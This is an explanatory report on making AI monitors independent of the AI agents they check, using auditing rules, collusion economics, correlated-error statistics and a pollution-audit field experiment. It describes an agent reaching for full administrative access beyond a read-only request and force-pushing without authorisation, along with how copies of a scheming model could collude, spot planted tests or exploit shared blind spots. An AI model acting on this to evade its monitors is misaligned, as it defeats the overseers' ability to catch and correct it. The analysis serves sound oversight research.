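# Independence requirements for AI systems that monitor other AI systems

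## What independence means when one AI system monitors another

AI developers now use AI models to check the work of other AI models. The checking model, called the monitor, reads the actions, outputs or reasoning of another system, called the monitored system, and reports whether something is wrong. The two often come from the same developer, and sometimes they are copies of one model. Auditors have long worked under rules that keep them from favouring the companies they check. Independence requirements would apply the same kind of rules to AI monitors.

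One example is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which someone inside the company asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A second model compared the command with the request and blocked it. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made this automatic check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Before then, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve such commands one by one.

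Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent. The monitor doesn't check routine actions such as reading a file. It screens all other actions in a quick first pass, then reasons about the suspicious ones in a slower second pass. A blocked agent may look for a safer route, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

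Developers give this work to models because people cannot keep up with it. A programmer may face hundreds of permission requests in a day, and Anthropic found that users approved 97% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they can say no when a question seems worth their attention. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. These are Anthropic's own figures. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, so programmers guarding real work may do better, though even three times the testers' rate would be far below the monitor's.

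OpenAI monitors its internal agents with several automated layers. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the first layer is activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals. The later stages are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during both training and internal use. Some monitors also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, counts any automated system that reads this reasoning and flags potential harm as a chain-of-thought monitor.

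The programmers who clicked "approve" were poor monitors, but a second Claude model has far more in common with the agent than they did, and a developer has to decide how far to believe its reports. Researchers call a monitor trusted if its developers judge it very unlikely to let bad actions pass on purpose, and untrusted if it is capable enough that they cannot rule this out. Trusted monitors are usually weaker models, and they may still be easy to fool, since trust here concerns only intent. The page on *untrusted monitoring* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes the usual arrangement, in which the monitor is another instance of the model it watches, so if one is scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), both are. Developers consider running that risk because a copy can follow what a strong model is doing, while a weaker model may be unable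 to.

### Independence in auditing

An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells outsiders whether the accounts are reliable. Because the company pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to give a favorable opinion, and an opinion meant to please the client is of little use to investors. The profession therefore has independence rules, which many countries back with law. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the international code.

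IESBA's *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also known as independence in fact, is a state of mind that lets an auditor reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. An auditor whose brother runs the client's finance department might judge the accounts fairly and still lack independence in appearance. Outsiders need independence in appearance because they cannot observe the auditor's state of mind.

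A monitor is independent in fact if its verdict depends on the evidence and not on ties to, or traits shared with, the monitored system. Developers can test this by giving the monitor the same log a thousand times, changing only the name of the system that produced it, and counting how often the verdict changes. Nobody can do this with a human auditor, who would remember the first reading. Developers can test other influences the same way, but only those they think to vary. The appearance of independence still matters, since an outsider who learns that a company's model has cleared another of its models has good reason to ask for the measurements.

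IESBA groups threats to independence into five types. When a threat is too large, the accountant must remove the circumstance that creates it, apply a safeguard or give up the work.

| Threat | Definition | Example | A usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgement | The auditor owns shares in the client | Another firm repeats part of the work |
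| Self-review | The accountant fails to judge properly some earlier work, their own or a colleague's, on which they now rely | The auditor reports on a financial system after installing it | Someone from outside the team reviews the work |
| Advocacy | The accountant promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers | The auditor argues the client's side in a lawsuit | Separate teams with separate reporting lines do the audit and the other work |
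| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic or too accepting | A team member has worked on the same client for many years | The firm rotates the partner in charge |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | A reviewer reports directly to the partner whose work is under review | The firm changes the reporting line |

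### The five threats for a model

A monitor has no salary, career or client, but each threat has some counterpart.

The self-review threat carries over most directly. It arises when a model judges its own output, either within one session or through a fresh copy that receives the output as if someone else had produced it. IESBA already extends the threat to work by anyone in the same firm. Its example of technology built on the accountant's or the firm's own judgement fits two models from one developer fairly well. The mechanism must differ, though, because people defend old work out of pride or a dislike of admitting mistakes, while a fresh copy reviewing code has no memory of writing it. If the copy favours the code anyway, it may be responding to marks of its own style or applying the same idea of good code that produced the work.

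For an AI monitor, the familiarity threat comes from memory of past dealings. A developer can start a monitor on every case with no memory of earlier ones, which no audit firm can do with its partners. The threat returns if the monitor keeps notes between cases or reads a long session in which everything so far was harmless. Anthropic saw a small version of this when its monitor let some dangerous actions through after treating a user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. In the experiment with paid testers, however, the monitor blocked commands at the same rate regardless of session length. Those commands were blatant, and familiarity would more likely affect doubtful cases.

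For an AI monitor, self-interest means having a stake in the consequences of its verdict. The code's definition covers "a financial or other interest", and a model can have only the non-financial kind. A monitor has such a stake if its verdict leads to something its training has disposed it to seek or avoid, such as its own replacement or the shutdown of the system it monitors. Only experiments can settle whether current models act on such stakes.

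The company running the monitor has a more ordinary interest in avoiding interruptions, which customers dislike, and this can lead it to design a laxer monitor. With the second pass, Anthropic's system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions instead of 8.5%, but it let through 17% of real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, instead of 6.6%. A looser threshold reduces detection, but it need not favour one agent over another, so it is a different problem from a lack of independence.

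The nearest counterpart to advocacy is a monitor that takes the agent's side. Its instructions might describe it as part of the agent's team, or it might accept the agent's account of what it did. To guard against the second problem, Anthropic removes the agent's prose and tool results before the monitor reads the session, leaving the user's messages and the agent's commands. The engineers worried that the agent might make persuasive excuses, such as claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. When they left the agent's messages and tool results in, the monitor did worse on their test set of overeager actions.

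Letting a monitor see only a model's actions has a drawback. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that monitors that read the model's chain of thought perform better. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, because a harmful intention may appear only in the reasoning, and a model that conceals its reasoning may still reveal its intention through its actions.

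Intimidation can affect an AI monitor, even though dismissal is not a hardship for a model in the way it is for an accountant. In one of IESBA's examples, an accountant feels pressure to agree because the client knows more about the matter. A trusted monitor also often knows less than the system it checks, since developers trust it partly because it is weak. It may have to judge a command it cannot fully follow, accompanied by a confident technical reason for running it. A developer who picks a weaker monitor to reduce the risk of deliberate deception may therefore end up with one that defers more to the system it checks.

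### Collusion, leniency and shared error

A monitor might have no memory of the agent, no stake in the outcome and no pressure on it, and still approve a bad action because it misunderstands the situation in the same way as the agent. The list of five threats does not distinguish this shared mistake from deliberate favouritism or unconscious bias. All three appear in the log as a bad action that the monitor approved.

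For example, in one of the misses that Anthropic describes, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a batch of proposed changes to shared code). The agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code and can destroy other people's work. The user never mentioned force-pushing, but the monitor allows it.

Suppose the cause was collusion, in which a monitor knowingly gives a false verdict that favours the monitored system. The monitor judged that the user had not authorised the force-push, but reported the opposite. The two models need not have communicated, since copies of one model might each predict what the other would do. Asking this monitor to look more carefully would not help, because it has already seen the problem. The developer needs a monitor with no motive to collude, or a check that the monitor cannot foresee, such as a back-check,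 which is an unannounced second examination of a sample of cases.

Leniency is any shift of verdicts in the monitored system's favour, whatever its cause. Collusion produces it, but so can unintentional bias, which distorts the monitor's assessment itself. For example, the monitor concludes that "clean up" covered the force-push, but would have concluded otherwise if an unfamiliar agent had issued the same command. IESBA allows for the human equivalent when it warns that bias may be conscious or unconscious. When the bias is unintentional, the developer should find and remove whatever causes it, such as signs of who issued the command.

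In shared error, two models get a case wrong in the same way because they resemble each other, and the monitor favours nobody. The agent took "clean up" as permission to rewrite history, and the monitor, which had much the same training, interpreted it the same way. Hiding the agent's identity would not help, because this monitor would make the same mistake about anyone's force-push. A monitor with different training, or a person, might interpret the request differently. A fixed rule that force-pushing always needs explicit permission would mean the monitor didn't have to interpret the request.

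Developers can separate some of these causes by showing the monitor the same command with a different apparent author. If the verdict changes, that suggests leniency, deliberate or not. If the monitor repeats a wrong verdict, that suggests a shared error or a case that is hard for any model. Telling collusion from unintended leniency is harder because it requires evidence about intent, which might come from the monitor's written reasoning or from its answer to the same question when the answer has no consequences.

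In Anthropic's results, 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine, got through the monitor. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but then accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. This looks like unintentional leniency, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests collusion. But all 52 actions came from Anthropic's own agent, so the results don't show whether the monitor would have been stricter with another developer's agent, or whether the agent and monitor simply both interpret users' permission broadly.

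Developers might apply four safeguards to monitors, based on human auditing and inspection. They can use rotation, replacing the monitor of a given system after a fixed time or number of cases. They can also choose a monitor from a different model family than the system it monitors, meaning that the two have different developers and different base models. With blind assignment, the monitor neither chooses its cases nor learns whose work they are. Finally, developers can hide the consequences of a verdict, so that the monitor judges a log without knowing whether a flag would lead to a warning, retraining or a shutdown.

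## Economic and statistical theory of collusion and shared error

Economists have studied for decades how an owner can rely on a supervisor who might collude with the worker. Their theory does not cover shared error, which requires statistical analysis.

### The price of a supervisor's silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the example of an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. On a fixed wage the engineer has no reason to lie, so the owner learns whatever the engineer knows for the cost of that wage. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer for a favorable report, the engineer has a reason to lie. In the most extreme version, where the owner can observe only that the pieces arrived, the owner gains nothing from hiring an engineer.

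Tirole published the standard form of the theory in 1986, and Mookherjee (2009) explains it step by step in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. A principal (the owner) employs an agent (the worker) whose productivity is either high or low, and only the agent knows which. A highly productive agent could slack off and blame bad conditions, so the principal has to offer a bonus that makes hard work worthwhile. The principal can also hire a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of the agent's productivity. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot forge it. If the principal sees proof of high productivity, the bonus is no longer necessary, so the agent would give the supervisor part of the bonus to hide the proof.

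The condition for an honest report takes a few lines of algebra. Let D be what concealment is worth to the agent, and let k be the share of any secret payment that reaches the supervisor. The share may be less than one because secret payments are awkward to make, and a favour is often worth less to the person who receives it than it costs the person who does it. Let R be the principal's reward for handing over the proof. If the agent pays b, the supervisor receives kb, and stays silent if kb is at least R. The agent will never pay more than D, so the two cannot strike a deal once

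R > kD.

Suppose concealment is worth 100 to the agent and 60% of any bribe reaches the supervisor. The supervisor can then receive at most 60, so a reward of 61 for reporting is enough to produce an honest report. If the reward is only 59, the agent can pay a bribe of 99, which gives the supervisor 59.4 and leaves the agent with a gain of 1.

In the 1986 version, side payments lose no value in transfer, so k is 1 and the reward must exceed 100. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) credits the version with costly side payments to Tirole's later work (1992) and traces the costs partly to the colluders' attitudes to risk. The principal can also lower D. If the bonus falls to 50, a reward just above 30 is enough, though the agent then has less reason to work hard. According to Mookherjee, the best contract combines a reward for the supervisor with a smaller bonus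 for the agent. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, collusion costs the principal nothing, because the supervisor will accept a lower basic wage in exchange for the chance of a reward, but a cautious supervisor demands compensation for the uncertainty.

### Rewards and bribes for an AI monitor

An AI monitor's closest equivalent to a reward is its score during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This scoring has already shaped which verdicts the monitor tends to give, so the monitor need not weigh the score against a bribe when it writes one. Applied to training, Tirole's condition requires a truthful flag to score higher than silence in every kind of case that matters. After training, the monitor's verdicts are no longer scored, and it may behave differently in cases unlike those it trained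 on. A developer could also promise the monitor something it seems to value, such as continued use, but the model may not respond as an employee would.

The monitored system has no money to bribe the monitor with. At most, it can offer arguments or promise to return the favour if their roles are ever reversed. A developer can block these offers by removing the system's prose from the record, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. This brings k close to zero, and according to the formula, even a tiny reward would then keep the monitor honest.

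But the formula assumes that the supervisor gains nothing from the concealment itself. If the monitor attaches a value V to the agent's success, it has a reason to stay silent without any payment, and the condition becomes

R > kD + V.

A copy of a scheming agent might have the same hidden aim, so V could be as large as the agent's own stake. With the earlier numbers and V at 100, the reward must exceed 160. Cutting off all contact between the two removes the 60 that comes from side payments but leaves the 100 that comes from V. Copies can therefore collude without side payments, and blocking the channel between them removes only the smaller part of the incentive.

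Human supervisors can also side with workers without taking money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state tobacco monopoly and an accounting agency and found that foremen mostly took the employees' side. Tirole expected hidden transfers to be mostly non-monetary in practice. He also argued that long relationships help sustain such arrangements, which would explain why some governments use independent, mobile corps of civil servants.

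This economic case for rotation applies only partly to AI. Starting a monitor without memory on every case already prevents long relationships. Replacing one copy with another does not change V, because the new copy has the same aims. Rotating between copies would therefore be almost useless against this kind of collusion, but rotating to a model with different aims might help.

In Tirole's model, the principal sets the bonus and so knows roughly what silence is worth. An AI developer doesn't know this value, V, or even whether it is above zero. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) studies a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, much like a developer with an untrusted monitor. Deterring collusion is expensive for this principal because honest auditors collect the reward too, but tolerating it makes audits a weaker deterrent. An AI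 developer mostly avoids the expense because a high training score costs nothing to give. The developer therefore has less reason than an employer to tolerate some collusion, but still has to guess how large a reward would be enough to prevent it.

### An outside auditor

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) adds a second kind of auditor to the theory. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager they check, while external auditors are costly but never collude. The principal can rely on the internal auditor for routine work and send the external one at random.

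A simplified calculation shows how this helps. Suppose an outside auditor re-examines a share a of the cases that the inside auditor clears, and always finds the truth. Concealment now works only part of the time, so it is worth (1 − a)D to the agent. The inside auditor also risks a penalty F for a false report. The report will be honest if

R + aF > k(1 − a)D.

If D is 100, k is 0.6, the penalty is 100 and outsiders audit one case in five, the right-hand side is 48 and the expected penalty is 20. The necessary reward therefore falls from 60 to 28.

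Kofman and Lawarrée found that punishing the manager more harshly raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the example, a fine of 50 for an exposed manager makes silence worth 150 and raises the necessary reward from 28 to 52. The principal has to weigh this against the possibility that the fine may discourage the manager from misbehaving. An AI developer faces a similar choice when a flag can lead to retraining or shutdown. More severe consequences give a sympathetic monitor more reason to stay silent, which is a theoretical argument for hiding the consequences of a verdict from it.

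In AI monitoring, the closest counterparts to the external auditor are a trusted monitor and a careful human reviewer. A trusted monitor is inexpensive to run but weak, which matters because auditors in Kofman and Lawarrée's theory are useful only if they have good information. A human reviewer may have better information but can examine only a small sample of cases.

Penalties may not deter a model, but back-checks can still expose a colluding monitor. If people re-examine a random 1% of cleared cases, and the monitor has cleared 300 bad actions, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The developer can then withdraw the monitor. However, one disastrous approval has a 99% chance of being missed, so sampling at this rate protects much better against repeated false verdicts than against a single well-chosen one.

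The principal also has to keep checking. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) studied a principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing, and found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when fraud is punished severely. A developer who drops the back-checks after a few quiet months would face much the same problem.

### Two supervisors and the problem with copies

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, show how a principal with no supervisor who is sure to be honest can still deter bribery by using two identical supervisors, both open to bribes. Both examine the same agent and report at the same time. If their reports differ, the truthful supervisor has evidence to prove it, and the principal rewards that supervisor and punishes the other. With a bribe B for each, a reward R and a punishment P, the payoffs are as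 follows, with the first supervisor's listed first.

| | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| First tells the truth | 0, 0 | R, B − P |
| First lies | B − P, R | B, B |

If the punishment P is at least as large as the bribe B, neither supervisor gains by lying while the other tells the truth. If the reward R for telling the truth exceeds B, neither gains by lying while the other lies. The agent must fund both bribes from its gain from concealment, so if that gain is 100, equal bribes can be at most 50 each. A reward and a punishment of 60 each would then make honesty the better choice whatever the other supervisor does.

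Paying two supervisors is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also considered sending the second only some of the time. If the second supervisor never learns that a first has already reported, or always learns it, collusion can survive any penalty, however large. When each supervisor expects the other to take the bribe, neither exposes the collusion, so the penalty is never imposed. The principal can break this by telling the second supervisor about the first only some of the time. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has just cleared a guilty agent is certain to earn the reward by exposing them, and so demands a bribe that the agent cannot profitably offer. For example, if the principal sends the second supervisor half the time, and mentions the first supervisor on half of those occasions, their conditions imply that a reward of 85 and a penalty of 220 prevent collusion over a gain of 100.

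AI developers have less need of this refinement, since running a second monitor on every case costs far less than hiring a second team of auditors. However, Kofman and Lawarrée note that the simple design works only if the supervisors cannot communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same game repeats. Two copies of one model may not need to communicate to collude, since each can predict the other's verdict.

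Suppose a monitor believes that its copy will give the same verdict as it does with probability c. If it lies, it expects B − (1 − c)P. If it tells the truth, it collects the reward only when the copy lies, so it expects (1 − c)R. Lying looks better whenever

B > (1 − c)(R + P).

If the bribe is 50 and the reward and punishment are each 60, this happens once c exceeds about 58%. A reward of 100 and a punishment of 900 raise the threshold to 95%, but copies reading the same log might well agree more often than that.

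The calculation applies only to a monitor that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. For a monitor that takes the copy's verdict as fixed, the table shows that telling the truth is the better choice whatever the verdict is. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of reasoning is rational, but a developer only needs to find out by experiment which kind the monitor uses. Until there is a good answer, developers should not count two copies as two supervisors who keep each other honest.

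### Splitting the evidence

The principal can also give each supervisor a different part of the job. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that splitting tasks and monitoring methods between several self-interested regulators can reduce each one's discretion and make collusion easier to prevent. In their model, the regulators propose the secret deals, and the result holds when they make only offers that the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics.

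A developer could have one monitor read an agent's commands and another read its chain of thought. A monitor that sees only half the record has a harder time judging what there is to hide, and it cannot be sure that its own silence will be enough to hide it. This could discourage even a sympathetic copy of the agent from lying, because it cannot measure the risk of being caught. However, splitting the record also makes honest monitors less accurate. A command to delete a folder and the reasoning behind it might each look harmless, even though reading them together would show that the folder held the only backup. Splitting works best where each part of the record is enough to reveal the violation on its own.

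The risk from collusion also depends on whether a monitor's verdict includes evidence. The supervisor in Tirole's model has hard evidence, while a monitor that only rates an action as suspicious offers an opinion. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that reports without proof can still be valuable when the supervisor and the agent collude, provided that each has information the other lacks. Copies of one model have less such information than two people do. A developer can bring an AI monitor closer to Tirole's case by requiring it to quote the command it objects to. This makes false accusations easy to catch, but the monitor can still fail to report a command it should object to.

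### Planted violations

A supervisor who reports no problems may not have looked for any. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes bribing a supervisor to misreport a finding from bribing one to stop monitoring. A supervisor may also stop monitoring without a bribe, because monitoring takes effort. For an AI monitor, that effort is computation, and a developer who trains it to give short answers that use little computation may teach it to check less carefully.

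*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), a draft of an article that appeared in 2012, describes a way to give a monitor a reason to do the work. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

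The payments have to reflect how rare the planted cases are. Suppose Ann takes money on 5% of nights and counting takes Bob effort worth 1. If both answers paid the same, Bob could say "all is well" every night without counting and be right 95% of the time. Under Rahman's formula, he instead receives 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for correctly reporting that all is well and 1/0.05, or 20, for correctly reporting a mismatch. He then earns an average of 1 a night if he always gives the same answer, whichever answer he picks. If he counts, he earns an average of 2 and spends 1 on effort, which also leaves him with 1. Slightly higher payments therefore make counting the better choice.

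Airports apply the idea by superimposing images of bombs on X-ray inspectors' screens, one of several real cases that Rahman lists. Anthropic similarly showed dangerous commands to its paid testers. A developer can train or test an AI monitor the same way, by inserting violations into ordinary logs and giving rare correct flags much more weight than common correct clearances.

Copying Ann's contract exactly would be a mistake, though. On nights when she leaves the till alone, Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch, even if a thief has been there. This is harmless in a theory where the worker behaves well whenever the contract works. But in real logs some unplanted actions are bad, and a monitor that loses points for flagging them would learn to flag planted violations and ignore real ones. A developer should score the monitor only on planted violations and on actions that people have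 confirmed to be harmless, because the correct answers for these are known.

The contract also fails if the worker tells the monitor which cases are tests. Rahman acknowledges this and finds that, with one worker and one monitor, the principal cannot stop the monitor from buying the information. A second worker would make a collusion-proof contract possible. AI developers can prevent the tip-off more simply by inserting a fake command into the log without telling the agent, but the monitor may recognise the fake by itself. A colluding monitor that can tell fakes from real violations can flag every fake, pass every real violation and get a perfect score. Violations that an agent really committed and that people caught make better tests than invented ones, provided that the monitor has not seen them before. Even then, a good score is stronger evidence that a monitor looks carefully than that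 it would report an agent whose aims it shares.

### How often two monitors miss the same violation

None of these rewards or penalties helps when both monitors are honest and simply fail to see the problem. Here the developer needs to know how often they fail together. Take a set of bad actions, and suppose one monitor misses a share p of them and another misses a share q. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss a share pq. If the misses have correlation r, then

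P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

This rearranges the ordinary definition of correlation. The correlation between two yes-or-no events is the rate at which they occur together minus the rate expected by chance, all divided by the product of their standard deviations. For an event with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

If each monitor misses 10% of violations, the square root is 0.09, and the joint miss rate rises quickly with the correlation.

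| Correlation r | Both monitors miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If two monitors each catch 90% of violations and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 55 violations in 1,000 get past both. A developer who assumes independence would expect only 10. The second monitor is still worth having because it nearly halves the misses, but it would cut them by 90% if the two monitors' errors were independent.

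The formula also shows when a weaker second monitor is the better choice. If the first monitor misses 10% of violations, adding one that misses 40%, with independent errors, gives a joint miss rate of 4%. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first one's, gives 5.5%. An independent second monitor could miss up to 55% of violations before losing this advantage. This is a good argument for pairing a strong monitor with a trusted but weaker one, or with one from another developer, if experiments show that their errors are less correlated.

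If an alarm from either of two monitors stops the agent, more independent monitors can be expected to interrupt somewhat more harmless work. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. The pair stops about 2% of harmless actions if their errors are independent, but about 1.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because similar monitors raise many of their false alarms on the same actions.

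For larger groups, statisticians use the effective number of independent judges. If n monitors have equally variable errors and each pair has correlation r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, but correlated scores partly repeat one another, so averaging them reduces the variance by less. The effective number of monitors is the number of independent monitors whose average score would have the same variance. Nine monitors have an effective number of 1.8 if the correlation between each pair is 0.5, and 5 if it is 0.1. At a positive correlation r, adding monitors can never raise the effective number above 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand monitors would reduce the variance less than two independent ones.

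The effective number describes how reliable the average score is, but not how likely every monitor is to miss the same violation. If three monitors each miss 10% of violations, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. At 1%, the third monitor catches most of the violations that the first two both miss, and at 5.5% it catches none of them. To find the actual share, a developer has to count the violations that all three miss.

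### When the monitored system chooses the cases

All of these figures depend on the assumption that violations are drawn at random from the test set. A monitored system may choose its actions, and an average gives little information about the cases it will choose.

Suppose two monitors share a blind spot covering 1% of possible violations, which both always miss. On the other 99%, their errors are independent and each misses about 9.1%. Each monitor then misses 10% overall, the correlation between their errors is only 0.09, and both miss 1.8% of violations. A system that commits only violations in the blind spot evades both monitors every time, even though these overall figures look almost as good as full independence.

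The risk from a blind spot depends on whether the monitored system can find it. A system that has to guess fails on its first attempt 98 times in 100, and may not get many more attempts if each block draws attention to it. A copy of the monitor can find the blind spot more easily, because its own judgement of an action is a good predictor of the monitor's. Choosing a monitor from a different model family may therefore shrink the shared blind spot, and it makes what remains harder for the monitored system to predict.

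An agent can end up choosing violations that the monitor misses without doing so deliberately. If a developer trains an agent and penalises every action the monitor flags, training favours the violations the monitor misses, along with the harmless actions it was meant to favour. A milder version can happen within one session, when an agent tries another route after each block until one passes. In both cases, the actions that are carried out are no longer a random sample, and the monitor's miss rate on them will be higher than in testing.

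Collusion can produce the same gap between testing and use. Two copies of a model might make fairly independent errors on ordinary test cases and give matching false verdicts only where a hidden aim is at stake. A low correlation between their errors in testing is therefore good evidence against widespread shared error but weak evidence against collusion. A developer can estimate the relevant risk better by measuring how often both copies miss the same violation, separately for each kind of violation, and judging the pair by its worst result instead of its average. This covers only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to test.

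## Field evidence on auditor assignment and rotation

In theory, auditors report more honestly when an outsider chooses them and someone rechecks a sample of their work. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested both ideas on working auditors in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited in three different seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its readings to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. An honest audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and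 both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random used a new system, while the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
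|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-examination | Very little | Unannounced back-checks of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. These colleges never audited this class of plant, so they did not compete for the auditors' business. The staff measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that 20% of visits would be back-checked, but not which ones. In the first year, there was no stated penalty for an inaccurate report. In the second, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter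 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the pollution auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants complied when they did not. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and placed 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% fell in that band and 59% were above the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have clustered under the limit too. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 56% in the back-checks. Duflo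 and colleagues count the difference, 29% of readings, as false reports of compliance.

Under the new system, this gap shrank by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, puts the drop at 28% in its summary *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The Board's penalties explain this pattern fairly well. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just over the limit,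 but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where a bad report was likely to bring a penalty. Only the plants had to expect that penalty, though, and an auditor could have measured the wastewater just as well without knowing what the Board would do.

The trial also tested more frequent inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report, describes how the Board roughly doubled its own inspections at a random half of plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The preliminary estimate was a drop of about 0.1 standard deviations, which is too uncertain to prove that improving audits works better than adding inspections. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't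 expect much from running a monitor more often if little happens after a flag.

### The same auditors under two systems

The new system might have produced better reports simply by attracting better auditors. To rule this out, Duflo and colleagues used auditor fixed effects, which give each audit firm its own baseline in the analysis. The estimate then comes only from firms that worked under both systems at once. There were nine such firms in the first year and fifteen in the second.

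Suppose a strict firm reports 60% of readings as compliant at plants that hired it and 45% at plants assigned to it, while a lax firm reports 95% and 75%. An analysis with firm fixed effects ignores the gap between the two firms and combines their drops of 15 and 20 points. In the real data, assigned plants were 18 points less likely to get a compliant reading when the analysis included fixed effects, and 15 points less likely when it did not. The same firms therefore reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them.

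This also counts against extra income or the knowledge that researchers were watching as explanations, because either should have changed a firm's work at all of its plants. The evidence is weaker when the comparison uses only readings with a matching back-check, because there were far fewer of them. The effect is in the same direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The same audit firm reported honestly at plants it was assigned to and falsely under another arrangement in the same year, so a test of its work at assigned plants would have been a poor guide to its work elsewhere. AI developers run a similar risk if they choose a monitor by its test results.

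### Why the four changes cannot be separated

Every plant under the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small are too few plants for a useful estimate.

Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail alone. A higher fee without back-checks would let the auditor keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks without random assignment would be a weak deterrent, because auditors seeking more work from plants would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would also be insufficient if the fee was too low to pay for real measurements.

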